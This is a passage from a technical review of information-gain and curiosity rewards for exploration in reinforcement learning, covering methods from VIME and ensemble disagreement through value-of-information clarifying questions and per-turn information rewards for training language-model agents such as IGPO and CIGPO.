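where $\lambda$ is the step size and $s'$ is the state that followed action $a$ in state $s$. The derivative measures how strongly the observation pulls on a weight, and $\sigma_i$ measures how unsure the agent still is about it. A weight adds to the reward only if both are large. As data accumulate, the bell curves become narrower and the reward shrinks. The method finally divides each reward by a typical value from recent attempts, based on their medians.

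The main tests used simulated control tasks with hardly any task reward. In one, an underpowered car had to rock its way out of a valley and received a reward of 1 for escaping. In another, a two-legged "cheetah" received nothing until it had run five units forward. Agents that explored by adding random noise to their controls almost never reached the goal in any task, and a bonus for prediction error from the same kind of network also did poorly. With VIME, agents reached the goal in most cases. A two-link robot that had to collect apples and avoid bombs also learned coordinated swimming with VIME, on a task where earlier methods had made no progress. The weight of the intrinsic reward could vary widely without harm, although a very high weight made agents neglect the task to explore. None of the tasks included a distracting source of noise, such as a television, so they did not test how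 well VIME ignores one.

VIME is also slow, because each reward requires a forward and a backward pass through the Bayesian network (*VASE*, 2019). Achiam and Sastry replaced information gain with plain surprise, which ran faster but did not explore as well. How well VIME explores also depends on how it estimates the network's uncertainty. *Noisy Natural Gradient as Variational Inference* (2017) used a better estimation method with the same reward and policy-learning algorithm, and exploration became considerably more efficient on all three tasks tested.

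### Disagreement between models

VIME can compute a reward only after the agent has acted. Mutual information is symmetric, though, so the expected gain can also be written in terms of predictions:

$$I(s';\theta) = H\big(\text{average prediction}\big) - \text{average of } H\big(\text{each prediction}\big)$$

This version can be computed without updating the belief or making an observation. It needs several models that are all plausible given the data, in practice an ensemble of separately trained neural networks. If each network is confident but they predict different things, the average prediction has high entropy and the individual predictions have low entropy, so the difference is large.

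One model might set the sensor's hidden bit to 1 and another might set it to 0. Their predictions for the first reading differ, and the formula again gives $1 - 0.469 = 0.531$ bits. For the screen, both models give every pattern a probability of 1/8, so the formula gives $3 - 3 = 0$ bits.

Because the agent can calculate disagreement in advance, it can plan a route to a place where it will learn something, even if the steps along the way teach it nothing. Caron and colleagues name Plan2Explore (Sekar and colleagues, 2020) as one method that plans several steps ahead for information gain. An earlier one is MAX (model-based active exploration). *Receding Horizon Curiosity* (Schultheis, Belousov and colleagues, 2019) objects that MAX needs a lot of computation, since it solves a whole reinforcement-learning problem inside its model to choose a few exploratory actions. Theepaper's own method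 uses a simpler Bayesian model, for which the information gain of a planned sequence has an exact formula if each state is assumed to turn out as predicted. On three classic control tasks, this method learned an accurate model fastest, followed by MAX. Agents that received one-step bonuses for prediction error or information gain came last, which suggests that an agent needs planning to get the full benefit of an information reward.

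Caron and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2025 with a version of the car in the valley whose motion was more random at high speeds and near the bottom. As a randomly acting agent gathered data, the ensemble's disagreement fell towards zero, while prediction error and the total entropy of the predictions levelled off well above zero. Caron and colleagues then gave a planning agent 1,000 steps to escape in each of 20 separate runs. It escaped in 18 runs with disagreement as the bonus and in 8 with total entropy. When the noise was the same everywhere, it escaped in 17 and 10 runs, respectively. In that easier case, an agent that received either bonus but didn't plan scored no better than one acting at random. Planning without any intrinsic reward also helped little in a separate set of mazes, so neither planning nor the bonus explains the success alone.

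They also prove that the reward fades as data accumulate. The information gain of a further transition converges to zero, and the agent's estimates of how good each state is converge to those for the task reward alone. For one standard class of models, the guaranteed rate is $n^{-1/(2+d/\alpha)}$, where $n$ is the number of observations, $d$ is the number of input dimensions, and a higher $\alpha$ means smoother dynamics. With $\alpha = 2$, halving the bound takes 8 times as much data in two dimensions and 4,096 times as much in 20. In an environment with many input dimensions, the intrinsic reward can therefore still be distorting behaviour when training ends.

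### Learning progress and in-context learners

Schmidhuber's proposal to reward improvement in the predictions, usually called learning progress, approaches the same goal without an explicit belief. Elmoznino and colleagues write it as

$$r_t = \log_2 p(o_t \mid \hat\theta_t) - \log_2 p(o_t \mid \hat\theta_{t-1})$$

where $\hat\theta_{t-1}$ is the model before it learned from observation $o_t$ and $\hat\theta_t$ is the model afterwards. Before the first sensor reading, the agent gives a 1 a probability of 0.5. Once it has seen a 1, it would predict the same reading again with probability $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$. The learning progress is $\log_2(0.82/0.5) = 0.714$ bits, somewhat more than the true gain of 0.531. The screen's patterns have a probability of 1/8 before and after, so their learning progress is 0.

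Measuring the model's improvement usually takes a lot of computation, because the model has to train on each new observation first. Elmoznino and colleagues asked whether in-context learning could remove this obstacle. An in-context learner is a sequence model, such as a transformer, that adapts its predictions to the history in its input while its weights stay fixed. It "learns" from an observation as soon as the observation enters its input, with no training step.

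Learning progress is awkward to compute this way because it requires the probability that the updated model would give to the transition it has just seen, from the same starting state. A sequence model predicts what comes after the end of its input. Suppose an agent in room A pushes a door and arrives in room B. Its history now ends in B, so the model predicts what pushing the door would do from B. To score the old transition, the model would have to apply what it learned from arriving in B to a prediction from A, but it has no separate belief to use for that prediction. Elmoznino and colleagues also prove, more generally, that in environments where each state depends on the last one and is partly random, no formula using finitely many of the learner's predicted probabilities equals the information gain in every case.

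The difficulty disappears if the result of an action doesn't depend on the current state, as with the sensor, where one reading doesn't affect the next. Statisticians call this setting experimental design. The agent can calculate how probable the same result would be if it repeated the action, which gives the 0.82 above. In this setting, learning progress never underestimates the information gain on average.

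Elmoznino and colleagues add a reward that approaches the information gain from below. It measures how much better the learner predicts all later observations when its input includes the current one. If the agent reads the sensor twice, the reward for the first reading averages 0.320 bits. With five readings, it averages 0.496 bits, close to the full gain of 0.531. The remaining difference is information that the later readings would have supplied anyway.

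They tested both rewards on three problems in this simple setting: mapping an unknown function, the code-breaking game Mastermind, and discovering rules for how potions transform stones. Without noise, a surprise reward worked about as well as these two in Mastermind and the potion game. They then added noise to both games. In Mastermind, for instance, they chose one colour at random and replaced it with a random colour wherever it appeared in a guess. With this noise, agents trained on surprise did worse than agents guessing at random, while the two new rewards still worked. In the function-mapping task, where some regions gave noisier measurements, the surprise-trained agent earned more reward as training went on, but its knowledge of the function got steadily worse.

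### How errors in the estimate let noise back in

Noise has zero information gain only if the agent's model allows for noise. Suppose the agent with the screen believes the patterns follow a fixed but unknown sequence, and considers every sequence equally likely. Each new pattern then rules out seven-eighths of the remaining sequences, so the information gain is 3 bits per look, the same as the surprise. The calculation is correct for that belief, but the belief is wrong, and the agent never leaves the screen. Caron and colleagues' proof that the reward fades excludes this case by assuming the agent initially gives some probability to dynamics close to the true ones.

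Ensembles can cause a milder version of this mistake when they have little data. Suppose two models have each been trained on only a few patterns. One gives pattern A a probability of 1/2, the other gives pattern B a probability of 1/2, and both divide the rest equally among the other seven. Their average prediction has an entropy of 2.66 bits and each individual prediction has 2.40, so they disagree by 0.26 bits. That is more than the 0.21 bits from a second sensor reading, so the agent will choose the screen. More data should bring the models into agreement, so the distraction is temporary if they train well. The opposite error, which is harder to notice, occurs when all the models make the same wrong prediction about an unfamiliar place. Their disagreement is then zero, and the agent gets no information reward for going there.

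In VIME, random outcomes keep the squared derivative in the formula large however much the network has learned. The reward for them falls only as the bell curves narrow, so if the approximation leaves the standard deviations too large, the agent keeps earning reward from noise. Dividing the reward by a typical recent value can make this worse. If the typical reward falls from 0.5 to 0.005, it is still 1 after division, and a noisy region where the reward has fallen more slowly will stand out. Houthooft and colleagues defend the division on the grounds that differences between rewards vanish once the model is fully learned, but an agent has to explore long before that.

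For in-context learners, the reward based on later predictions fails in another way outside experimental design. If the screen holds each random pattern for two steps, seeing a pattern appear makes the next observation fully predictable. The agent then earns 3 bits of reward, although it has learned nothing about how the screen works. The learner's predictions may also be wrong. Elmoznino and colleagues trained their learner on histories of random actions, and warn that such a model gets less accurate on the more informative histories that a trained agent seeks out. They add that large pretrained models are often poorly calibrated, meaning their probabilities don't match those a Bayesian calculation would give. This is a concern for any reward computed from a language model's probabilities.

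## Does a correct information-gain reward always lead to the most useful knowledge?

Suppose none of these errors occurs, so the agent's belief allows for the true environment, the information gain is exact, and the agent finds the policy that earns the most of it. What the agent learns then depends only on how the reward is defined. Viteri and colleagues study this case by proving which policies are best under several intrinsic rewards, in environments simple enough to analyse completely.

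### The alarm

Their main example is the machine with the optional inspection, mentioned earlier. It has an alarm that either rings once, after an unknown delay, or never rings. At startup the agent irreversibly chooses to inspect the machine or to play. If it inspects, it learns whether the alarm will ever ring, and the display then switches off. If it plays, it gets no such report, but the display stays on and shows a random colour and a digit that the agent controls with its buttons. In both modes, the agent alternates between looking at the display and checking the alarm, and it notices if the alarm rings.

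Inspecting gives strictly better evidence than playing. An agent that inspected could produce the kind of record a playing agent would have, by flipping coins for the colours and copying its own alarm checks. But a playing agent can't determine what the inspection would have reported, because the alarm might still ring after any number of silent checks.

Several common rewards still lead the agent to play. A surprise reward does so because the colours stay unpredictable. So does a count-based bonus of $1/\sqrt{N+1}$, where $N$ is how often the agent has already seen the same reading. After an inspection, almost every reading is a zero, while the active display keeps the readings varied. Over 100 steps, playing earns a total bonus of roughly 30, and inspecting earns at most about 20. Empowerment rewards the agent for how strongly its actions can influence what it will observe. It gives 1 bit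 each time the agent looks at an active display, because the buttons set the digit, and nothing once the display is off.

To calculate information gain, Viteri and colleagues give the agent a starting belief. The alarm never rings with probability 1/2, rings at the first check with probability 1/4, at the second with probability 1/8, and so on, which makes 2 bits of uncertainty in total. The average rewards for the first few steps, in bits, are then:

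| Step | Surprise: inspect | Surprise: play | Information gain: inspect | Information gain: play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Startup | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1st look at display | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1st alarm check | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| 2nd look at display | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2nd alarm check | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.49 |

The startup reading is equally surprising in both modes, but only the inspection's reading contains a bit about the alarm. The playing agent catches up at the alarm checks because it still has more to learn from them. With a discount factor of 0.9, inspecting earns 1.68 bits of information in total and playing earns 1.27. Viteri and colleagues prove that inspecting earns more at every discount factor between 0 and 1.

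### Four bits at once or three in stages

Information gain is one of several ways to reward a change in belief. Orseau and colleagues proposed two others in 2013. Write $q_\theta$ for the probability of a possible world $\theta$ before an observation and $p_\theta$ for its probability afterwards. The rewards are

$$r_{\text{Absolute}} = \sum_\theta |p_\theta - q_\theta|, \qquad r_{\text{Hellinger}} = \sum_\theta \big(\sqrt{p_\theta} - \sqrt{q_\theta}\big)^2$$

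Both also lead the agent to inspect the alarm. To separate them from information gain, Viteri and colleagues built an environment with four unknown bits, so 16 equally likely worlds. One opening action reveals all four bits immediately. The other reveals three of them, one per step, and makes the fourth impossible to learn. Without discounting, the total rewards are:

| Reward | All four bits at once | Three bits in stages |
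|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 4 | 3 |
| Brier (sum of squared changes) | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Hellinger | 1.50 | 1.76 |
| Absolute | 1.88 | 3 |

An agent maximising the Absolute or Hellinger reward therefore permanently gives up one bit of information. Under the Absolute reward, learning everything at once raises the true world's probability by 15/16 and lowers the others' by 15/16 in total, which earns 1.88. No single update can earn more than 2. But each halving of the candidates moves half the probability from those eliminated to those remaining and earns 1, so three halvings earn 3. The agent has the same preference at any discount factor from 0.9 upwards.

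Information gain avoids this because, on average, it equals the drop in entropy. Without discounting, the drops at each step add up to the starting entropy minus the final entropy, whatever happened in between, so splitting a lesson into small steps earns no extra reward. Potential-based shaping, which adds rewards without changing the best policy, relies on a similar cancellation. A designer who rewards each step for how far the belief moved, using a convenient distance measure, can lose this property without noticing.

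### When more information always earns more

The same cancellation supports a general guarantee when there are finitely many possible worlds, actions and observations, and the agent starts by giving every world a nonzero probability. Viteri and colleagues prove that a policy that collects strictly better evidence than another also earns strictly more undiscounted information gain. If some policy can learn everything there is to learn, the policies with the highest total information gain are exactly those that do.

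The proof uses the probability of the least likely world to show that a small average error guarantees a small error in every world. If a method of reconstructing missing evidence has an average error of 0.001, and the least likely world has a probability of 0.01, the error in any world is at most 0.1.

With infinitely many possible worlds, there is no smallest probability, and the alarm example shows the problem this can cause. Every policy has the same total undiscounted information gain, 2 bits, so an agent maximising that total has no reason to inspect. After ten silent checks, an agent that keeps playing gives a later alarm a probability of only 1 in 1,025, and this keeps falling. Its uncertainty vanishes on average, but if the alarm is going to ring at check 1,000, the agent will spend most of the time until then almost certain, wrongly, that it won't ring. In the long run, the playing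 agent does as well as one that inspects if rare worlds count in proportion to their probability, but it does badly if the evidence has to be reliable in every world.

Discounting breaks the tie in the alarm example, but it can cause a different mistake. Suppose one action reveals a single bit now and prevents the agent from learning anything else, while another reveals both that bit and a second one, but only after ten steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, the two later bits are worth 0.70, so the agent takes the single bit. With 0.95 they are worth 1.20, so it waits. The guarantee for finitely many worlds applies only to undiscounted totals.

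It also requires the agent to maximise the total gain, which is harder than choosing the action with the largest immediate gain. *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (2026) tests the easier method in four small environments, using exact information gain. In all four, the expected gain of the first action is zero. In one, a slot-machine problem with a hidden cheat, the agent can discover the cheat only by pulling two particular arms in order, and neither pull is informative alone. Choosing one step at a time failed in two of the environments, while comparing whole sequences of actions succeeded in all four.

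Viteri and colleagues also construct a score that rises with every improvement in evidence, even with infinitely many worlds. It directly measures how well a policy's record could substitute for the records of other policies. But they prove that no algorithm can evaluate such a score in general. Their tests of simplified versions also gave mixed results, so the score is not yet a practical replacement.

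### Information that doesn't matter

So far, "better" has meant more evidence about the world, whether or not that evidence is useful. In another of Viteri and colleagues' examples, there are two unknown bits. The agent's first action reveals whichever bit it chooses, and it can never learn the other. The information-gain reward is 1 bit either way. If one bit represents whether a bridge will hold and the other represents the bridge's colour, the reward gives the agent no reason to prefer learning whether the bridge will hold.

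The original measure of information gain, in Lindley's *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (1956), did not account for how useful the knowledge would be. Lindley intended it for experiments whose purpose is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". An agent with a task usually needs knowledge to make decisions.

Gruaz and colleagues' simulated mazes show that an information-gain reward can slow discovery even when exploration is the only task. Some mazes had a "sink" room with 50 extra one-way connections leading into it. The reward encouraged agents to try every unknown action, and many of those actions returned them to the sink. Each return improved their model of the maze but brought them no closer to its undiscovered parts, which agents seeking novelty found faster.

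Decision theory has a measure that takes the use of an answer into account, called the value of information. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, write it for a question $q$ as

$$\text{VoI}(q) = \mathbb{E}_y\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim b_y} U(\theta,a)\Big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim b}\, U(\theta,a)$$

Here $b$ is the agent's current belief, $b_y$ is its belief after answer $y$, and $U(\theta,a)$ is the task reward for action $a$ if the truth is $\theta$. The formula subtracts the highest task reward the agent can expect now from the highest it can expect after hearing the answer. The agent asks only if the difference exceeds the penalty for bothering the user.

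In the shop assistant example, the customer is equally likely to want any of four orders cancelled, and cancelling the right one earns a task reward of 1. Acting at once succeeds with probability 1/4. Asking the clothing question first increases that probability to 1/2, so the question raises the expected reward by 0.25. Suppose the customer says yes, and the shirt and the coat are in one parcel that the shop can only cancel as a whole. Asking which of the two the customer means would yield another full bit about the order, but it would not raise the expected reward, because the assistant will cancel the same parcel whatever the answer.

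The usefulness of information also depends on the stakes. Dong and colleagues tested a guessing game that awarded 1 point for naming the right animal and 10 for naming the right disease. If a question raises the chance of success from 60% to 70%, it is worth 0.1 points for the animal and 1 point for the disease. With a penalty of 0.5 points per question, the agent should ask only about the disease, even if both answers provide the same number of bits. Across this game, flight booking and online shopping, their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The alternatives included asking a fixed number of questions and asking until the model was confident enough.

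### Comparing the two on clarifying questions

A more direct comparison comes from Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*. Their agent, REVOIR, answers ambiguous requests and asks a question only when

$$\mathbb{E}_y\big[V_{\text{act}}(b_y)\big] - \text{cost} > V_{\text{act}}(b)$$

where $V_{\text{act}}$ is the task reward it expects from acting on a belief. If the user can correct a wrong answer, $V_{\text{act}}$ also includes the value of trying again after the correction. A language model supplies each part of the calculation. It proposes five interpretations of the request, rates how well each fits the conversation, and suggests five questions. For each question it then imagines the user's reply under every interpretation and estimates how good the resulting answer would be.

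Information gain is a special case of this rule. If the task reward is $\log b(\theta)$, the log of the probability that the belief gives to the true intent, then the expected reward for acting is $-H(b)$ and the benefit of asking is $H(b) - \mathbb{E}_y[H(b_y)]$, the expected information gain. *Search as Computation Allocation* (Tuisov, 2026) proves the matching result for computations in general. Information gain equals the one-step value of information when the agent's final task is to report probabilities and its penalty is the negative log of the probability it gave the truth. For other tasks, the paper shows that picking the most informative option can capture an arbitrarily small share of the available value. But if the possible losses are bounded and depend only on the target, an observation that gives little information about the target can't have much value.

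Nguyen-Hien and colleagues used the special case to build a rival agent that was identical except that it rewarded a sharper belief instead of a better answer. Both worked on a set of ambiguous factual questions, with a language model playing the user and another scoring the answers from 0 to 1. With Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, each agent's best results were:

| Setting | Agent | Correctness | Questions and corrections |
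|---|---|---|---|
| First answer is final | Value of information | 0.553 | 5.6 |
| First answer is final | Information gain | 0.540 | 5.3 |
| User can correct answers | Value of information | 0.569 | 3.6 |
| User can correct answers | Information gain | 0.577 | 6.9 |

The agents differed very little in correctness, and the information-gain agent scored higher when users could correct it. When people compared pairs of answers and preferred one, the automatic score agreed with them in 41 of 57 cases, so a gap of 0.01 is weak evidence of a difference in quality. The agents differed more clearly in how many questions they asked. At the setting that penalized questions least, and with no chance to correct the first answer, the information-gain agent asked 9.1 questions and scored 0.536, while REVOIR asked 5.6 and scored 0.553. The information-gain agent kept asking while it was uncertain, even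 when the user's replies no longer improved its answer. REVOIR also asked fewer questions when users could correct it, because acting and being corrected was often penalized less than asking.

A second test used cooking tasks for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56% of the preferences of unfamiliar users, against 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask questions, and it asked roughly a fifth as many questions. This suggests that reasoning about value works better than a learned habit of asking, but the test didn't include the information-gain agent, so it can't show how much worse that agent would have done.

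### Choosing the target

Information gain can be measured for a chosen target instead of everything unknown about the world, and much of the relevance problem comes from choosing that target badly. *Pragmatic Curiosity* (2026) lists the optimum of a function, the output of an algorithm and later predictions as possible targets. In the shop, the designer can make the target "which cancellation to carry out" instead of "which order the customer means", so that the question about the shirt and the coat earns 0 bits. A question about the customer's favourite colour earns 0 bits under either target, unless the colour is a clue to the order.

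Even with a good target, an information-gain reward doesn't measure how much the information matters. If two suppliers' prices differ by a penny and the agent doesn't know which is cheaper, finding out yields a full bit about the best choice but saves at most a penny. The designer also has to subtract a separate penalty for asking. Both agents in the clarification study had this penalty, but the information-gain agent still asked more questions because it earned the same reward per bit even after more information had stopped improving the answer.

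Using the value of information instead requires estimating task reward before the task is finished. If that estimate is wrong, the estimated value of a question will be wrong too. REVOIR has no correct answer to check against, so a language model judges how well a draft would satisfy each imagined intent, without being able to check the facts. The final scoring rule also didn't penalise answers that covered several interpretations at once. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite often answered ambiguous questions this way, so its direct answers beat every method that asked questions.

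Practical methods also look only one question ahead, which Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. In the example with four separate orders, suppose a wrong cancellation now loses 3 points, a right one earns 1, and doing nothing earns 0. The clothing question leaves two orders, and guessing between them would lose a point on average, so the assistant would do nothing. The question's one-step value is therefore 0. "Is it the shirt?" has a one-step value of 0.25, because a yes allows a safe cancellation. But if the assistant may ask two questions, starting with clothing always identifies the order and earns 1 point, while starting with the shirt earns 0.5 on average. Information gain favours the clothing question from the start because it rewards narrowing down the orders, even when that only becomes useful after the next answer.

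Calculating the value of information also requires a decision that the information could improve. *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (2026) points out that some interviews have no such decision, because the interviewer wants to learn what a person knows before anyone has settled how to use it. Information gain can still apply there, as long as the designer can say what the interview is meant to find out.

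## How is information gain turned into a reward for language-model agents?

Training usually gives a language-model agent its task reward only after the last turn, which provides little information about which turns helped. With GRPO, the model also learns nothing from a group of attempts that all earn the same task reward. Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *InfoPO* that early in the training of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, such groups made up 31% of groups on a programming benchmark and 76% on τ²-Bench, where an agent serves simulated airline, retail and telecom customers.

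An information-gain reward can score each turn separately. To compute one for a language model, a designer has to choose a target, a scorer and the turns that can earn the reward. Published methods make these choices differently, so their rewards don't all measure the same thing.

### Better scores without better questions

An agent that learns only from the task reward can improve at a task without getting better at finding things out. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this information self-locking in *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents*. They distinguish the skill of choosing actions that bring in useful evidence from the skill of updating beliefs from that evidence.

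In one test, Zou and colleagues used MediQ, in which an agent questions a simulated patient before answering a medical question. They counted the new clinical facts each question revealed and tracked how far the agent's score for the correct hypothesis moved ahead of its score for the strongest rival. During training, the task reward rose and belief updating improved a little, but the questions revealed no more information than before, and sometimes less. The same thing happened in a task where the agent inferred a person's preferences by asking for comparisons between items.

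Zou and colleagues then replaced every reply from the patient with "Unknown". This lowered the agent's score from 41.25 to 30.50 before reinforcement learning, and from 61.00 to 55.50 afterwards. The trained agent therefore did better without the patient's replies than the untrained agent did with them. Training had mostly taught the agent to answer from the initial case description, and the benefit of the patient's replies had fallen by about half, from 10.75 points to 5.5. The trained agent also kept its first judgement more often.

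Poor questioning and poor belief updating reinforce each other. Suppose a question reveals that the patient takes a certain drug, but the agent doesn't revise its belief. Its final answer is the same as if it had never asked, so asking earns no extra task reward. An agent that asks fewer useful questions then gets less evidence to practise updating on. To check the first half of this explanation, Zou and colleagues kept the agent's questions and the replies fixed, but had hand-written rules or a stronger model update the beliefs. The informativeness of the questions then correlated much more strongly with the final reward.

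Their remedy, AREW, leaves the task reward unchanged. It uses a simple check to judge each step, such as whether a question brought new evidence, and shifts credit within an attempt from the poor steps to the good ones. Across nine tasks, it improved final performance by up to 60 points. The methods below go further by giving each turn its own reward.

### Rewarding a rise in the probability of the correct answer

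IGPO, the method that Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization*, trains agents that answer factual questions by searching the web. Its target is the correct answer, which the training data contains. After each turn, the method appends this answer to the conversation and reads off the probability that the model gives to each of its tokens. For an answer with tokens $a_1, \dots, a_L$, it computes

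$$p_t = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L} \log \pi(a_j \mid \text{question, turns } 1 \text{ to } t, a_{<j})\Big), \qquad r_t = p_t - p_{t-1}$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, which is also the scorer. The quantity $p_t$ is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so a long answer doesn't get a tiny value just because it has many tokens. The reward for a turn is the change in $p_t$.

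Suppose the answer has two tokens, and before a search the model gives them probabilities of 0.1 and 0.4. Their geometric mean is $\sqrt{0.04} = 0.2$. The search returns a relevant page, and the probabilities rise to 0.5 and 0.98, so their geometric mean rises to $\sqrt{0.49} = 0.7$. The reward for the search is $0.7 - 0.2 = 0.5$. If the next search returns a page about someone with the same name and the mean falls to 0.6, the reward for that search is −0.1.

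This differs from the information gain in the earlier examples, which depended on the whole belief. An agent rewarded for lowering entropy would gain by becoming confident in a wrong answer, whereas IGPO penalises the turn that misled it. But a difference in probabilities is not strictly a quantity of information. A rise from 0.01 to 0.11 and a rise from 0.50 to 0.60 both earn 0.1, although the logarithm of the probability rises by 2.4 nats in the first case and 0.18 in the second. IGPO therefore gives a relatively small reward for the first clue to a hard question.

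Every turn except the last can earn this reward. The last turn earns the task reward, which is an F1 score for word overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one, or a penalty if the output has the wrong format. IGPO pools all the rewards in a group of attempts and normalises them as GRPO does. Each turn's final advantage is the sum of its own normalised reward and those of all later turns, so an early search also gets credit for the later gains it made possible.

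Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B this way and tested it on seven sets of questions. Its average F1 score was 60.2 out of 100, against 51.9 for GRPO with the same settings. The largest gain, from 57.7 to 72.1, came on 2Wiki, where the agent has to combine several facts. They also trained both this model and a smaller one with each reward alone:

| Reward | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
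| Task reward only (GRPO) | 32.3 | 51.9 |
| Information gain only | 34.6 | 53.5 |
| Both | 48.9 | 60.2 |

Information gain alone worked slightly better than the task reward alone, and the combination was far better than either, especially for the smaller model. Small models more often fail every attempt at a question, so they more often get no signal from the task reward. The extra calculation added less than 0.02% to the time per training step. The main limitation of IGPO is that it needs a known correct answer, which open-ended tasks don't have.

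Pooling the rewards of all turns can make a good later turn look below average. Suppose the first searches in two attempts raise the probability by 0.40 and 0.20, and the second searches raise it by 0.10 and 0.02. The average of the four is 0.18, so the second search that gained 0.10 counts as below average, even though it was the better of the two. *A2TGPO* (Chen, Zong and colleagues, 2026) keeps IGPO's reward but compares each turn only with turns at the same position. Two attempts at the same question tend to be in similar situations after the same number of turns, though less so as the attempts diverge.

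A2TGPO also divides each of IGPO's sums by the square root of its number of terms, which keeps the sums on a similar scale even though early turns have more terms than late ones. It raises the limit on how much a single update can change the model's behaviour for informative turns and lowers it for uninformative ones. Across three base models, these changes raised scores over existing reinforcement-learning methods by an average of 1.75 points on questions that need several facts and 1.69 on simpler ones. This is much less than IGPO gained over GRPO, which suggests that having a reward for each turn matters more than how that reward is processed.

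### Freezing the scorer

IGPO's scorer changes during training. Once the model has memorised an answer, it may give that answer a probability of 0.9 before searching, so a search that used to earn 0.5 can now earn at most 0.1. Dou (2026), in *CIGPO*, instead computes the reward with a frozen reference model:

$$r_t = \log p_{\text{ref}}(y^* \mid q, e_1, \dots, e_t) - \log p_{\text{ref}}(y^* \mid q, e_1, \dots, e_{t-1})$$

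Here $y^*$ is the correct answer, $q$ is the question, and $e_1, \dots, e_t$ are the documents the agent has read so far. In the two-token example, the probability of the whole answer rises from 0.04 to 0.49, so the reward is $\ln(0.49/0.04) = 2.5$ nats.

Dou gives three reasons for freezing the scorer. The reward for a given document doesn't drift as the agent learns, the calculation is stable and reproducible, and GRPO training already keeps a frozen reference model to stop the agent from changing too much. A drawback is that a frozen scorer keeps rewarding facts the agent has since learned. *TIPS* uses a separate teacher model as the scorer and gives the gain as a potential-based shaping reward.

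Dou tested CIGPO on HotpotQA, another set of questions that require several facts. An agent based on Qwen2.5-3B could take up to three turns and choose which documents to read from a fixed collection. Outputs with the wrong format scored −2. With GRPO, the agent's F1 score (on a scale from 0 to 1) reached 0.430 after 50 training steps, but the agent then produced more and more malformed outputs, and by step 150 all of them were malformed. Every attempt scored −2, so every advantage was zero and the agent could not recover. With CIGPO, the F1 score was 0.429 at step 50 and rose to 0.518 by step 200, when 12% of outputs were malformed. Attempts that ended in a correct answer earned an average of 4.06 nats of information gain, compared with 2.10 for those that ended in a wrong one.

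The two methods were level at step 50, so CIGPO's advantage came from avoiding the collapse. Each group contained only two attempts, which makes identical rewards much more likely than in IGPO's groups of 16, and Dou did not test larger groups. The comparison with GRPO also can't show whether freezing the scorer helped, because GRPO has no information reward. F1 kept rising, but the share of answers that exactly matched the correct one fell from 24% at step 100 to 15% at step 200.

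### Rewarding questions that reveal the user's goal

When an agent serves a person, the target can be what that person wants. Deng and colleagues used τ-Bench, an earlier version of τ²-Bench, and made the simulated customers' requests vague. The main agent looks up orders and makes changes with software tools. After each tool call, a separate small model called the clarifier decides whether to ask the customer a question. The designers know the customer's true goal $G^*$ and have it written out in plain sentences. If the customer gives answer $A$ to question $Q$ after a conversation $x$, the reward is

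$$R = \frac{1}{L}\log P(G^* \mid x, Q, A) - \frac{1}{L}\log P(G^* \mid x)$$

where $L$ is the number of tokens in the goal. The scorer is the clarifier itself.

Bayes' rule explains what this measures. The customer's goal is fixed before the question, so, leaving aside the division by $L$, the reward equals

$$\log \frac{P(A \mid G^*, Q, x)}{P(A \mid Q, x)}$$

An answer earns a lot if it is much more likely from a customer with this goal than from customers in general. In the shop example, a customer who means the shirt always answers yes to the clothing question, while customers in general answer yes with probability 1/2, so the question earns 1 bit.

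In one of Deng and colleagues' examples, a customer wants to exchange synthetic sneakers for leather ones and pay with a gift card, but hasn't mentioned the card yet. Before any question, the average log-likelihood per token of the written goal is −3.2649. If the clarifier asks whether the customer still wants the exchange, the customer says yes and the figure drops to −3.3193. The question's reward is the change, about −0.05. If the clarifier asks how the customer wants to pay, the answer includes the gift card's number and the figure rises to −2.6153, for a reward of 0.6496. This raises the geometric mean probability per token from 3.8% to 7.3%.

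Deng and colleagues trained a clarifier based on Qwen3-1.7B on retail tasks, with a simulated customer who revealed details only in reply to specific questions. They tested it with five main agents on 115 new retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, a type not used in training. They report that the average success rate rose from 23.6% without a clarifier to 27.3% with one, although their figures for the individual agents average to 27.0%. The clarifier asked 1.2 questions per task but added only 0.3 steps overall, because the main agent needed fewer steps when it had better information. An untrained clarifier more than four times as large asked 2.6 questions per task and slightly lowered the success rate, to 23.0%.

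These gains are small in absolute terms. For the main agent based on Qwen3-8B, the improvement on retail tasks amounts to about two more successes out of 115. The stronger evidence is that all five agents improved, by 1.5 to 6.4 points. The main agent also had little room to improve. It succeeded on 18.0% of tasks when the customer explained everything at the start, and on 17.8% with the trained clarifier, so most of its failures had a cause other than missing information.

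Deng and colleagues also trained a clarifier on only the first term of the reward, the log-likelihood of the goal after the answer. Success with the same agent fell to 12.8%, below the 15.4% it reached without any clarifier. This is puzzling because subtracting the earlier log-likelihood should make no difference between questions in a group. They all follow the same conversation, so the subtraction changes their rewards by the same amount, which cancels when the training method subtracts the group average. The drop probably comes from how the two versions score a turn without a question, or from chance differences between training runs.

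### Rewarding feedback that changes the next action

IGPO, CIGPO and the clarifier all require the designer to know the correct answer or the user's goal. InfoPO does not. It measures how much the feedback after a turn affects what the agent does next. Suppose the agent takes a turn, receives feedback $o_t$ and then writes its next action, with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_L$. The model in training scores this same action twice, once with the real feedback in its input and once with the text "No information found." in its place:

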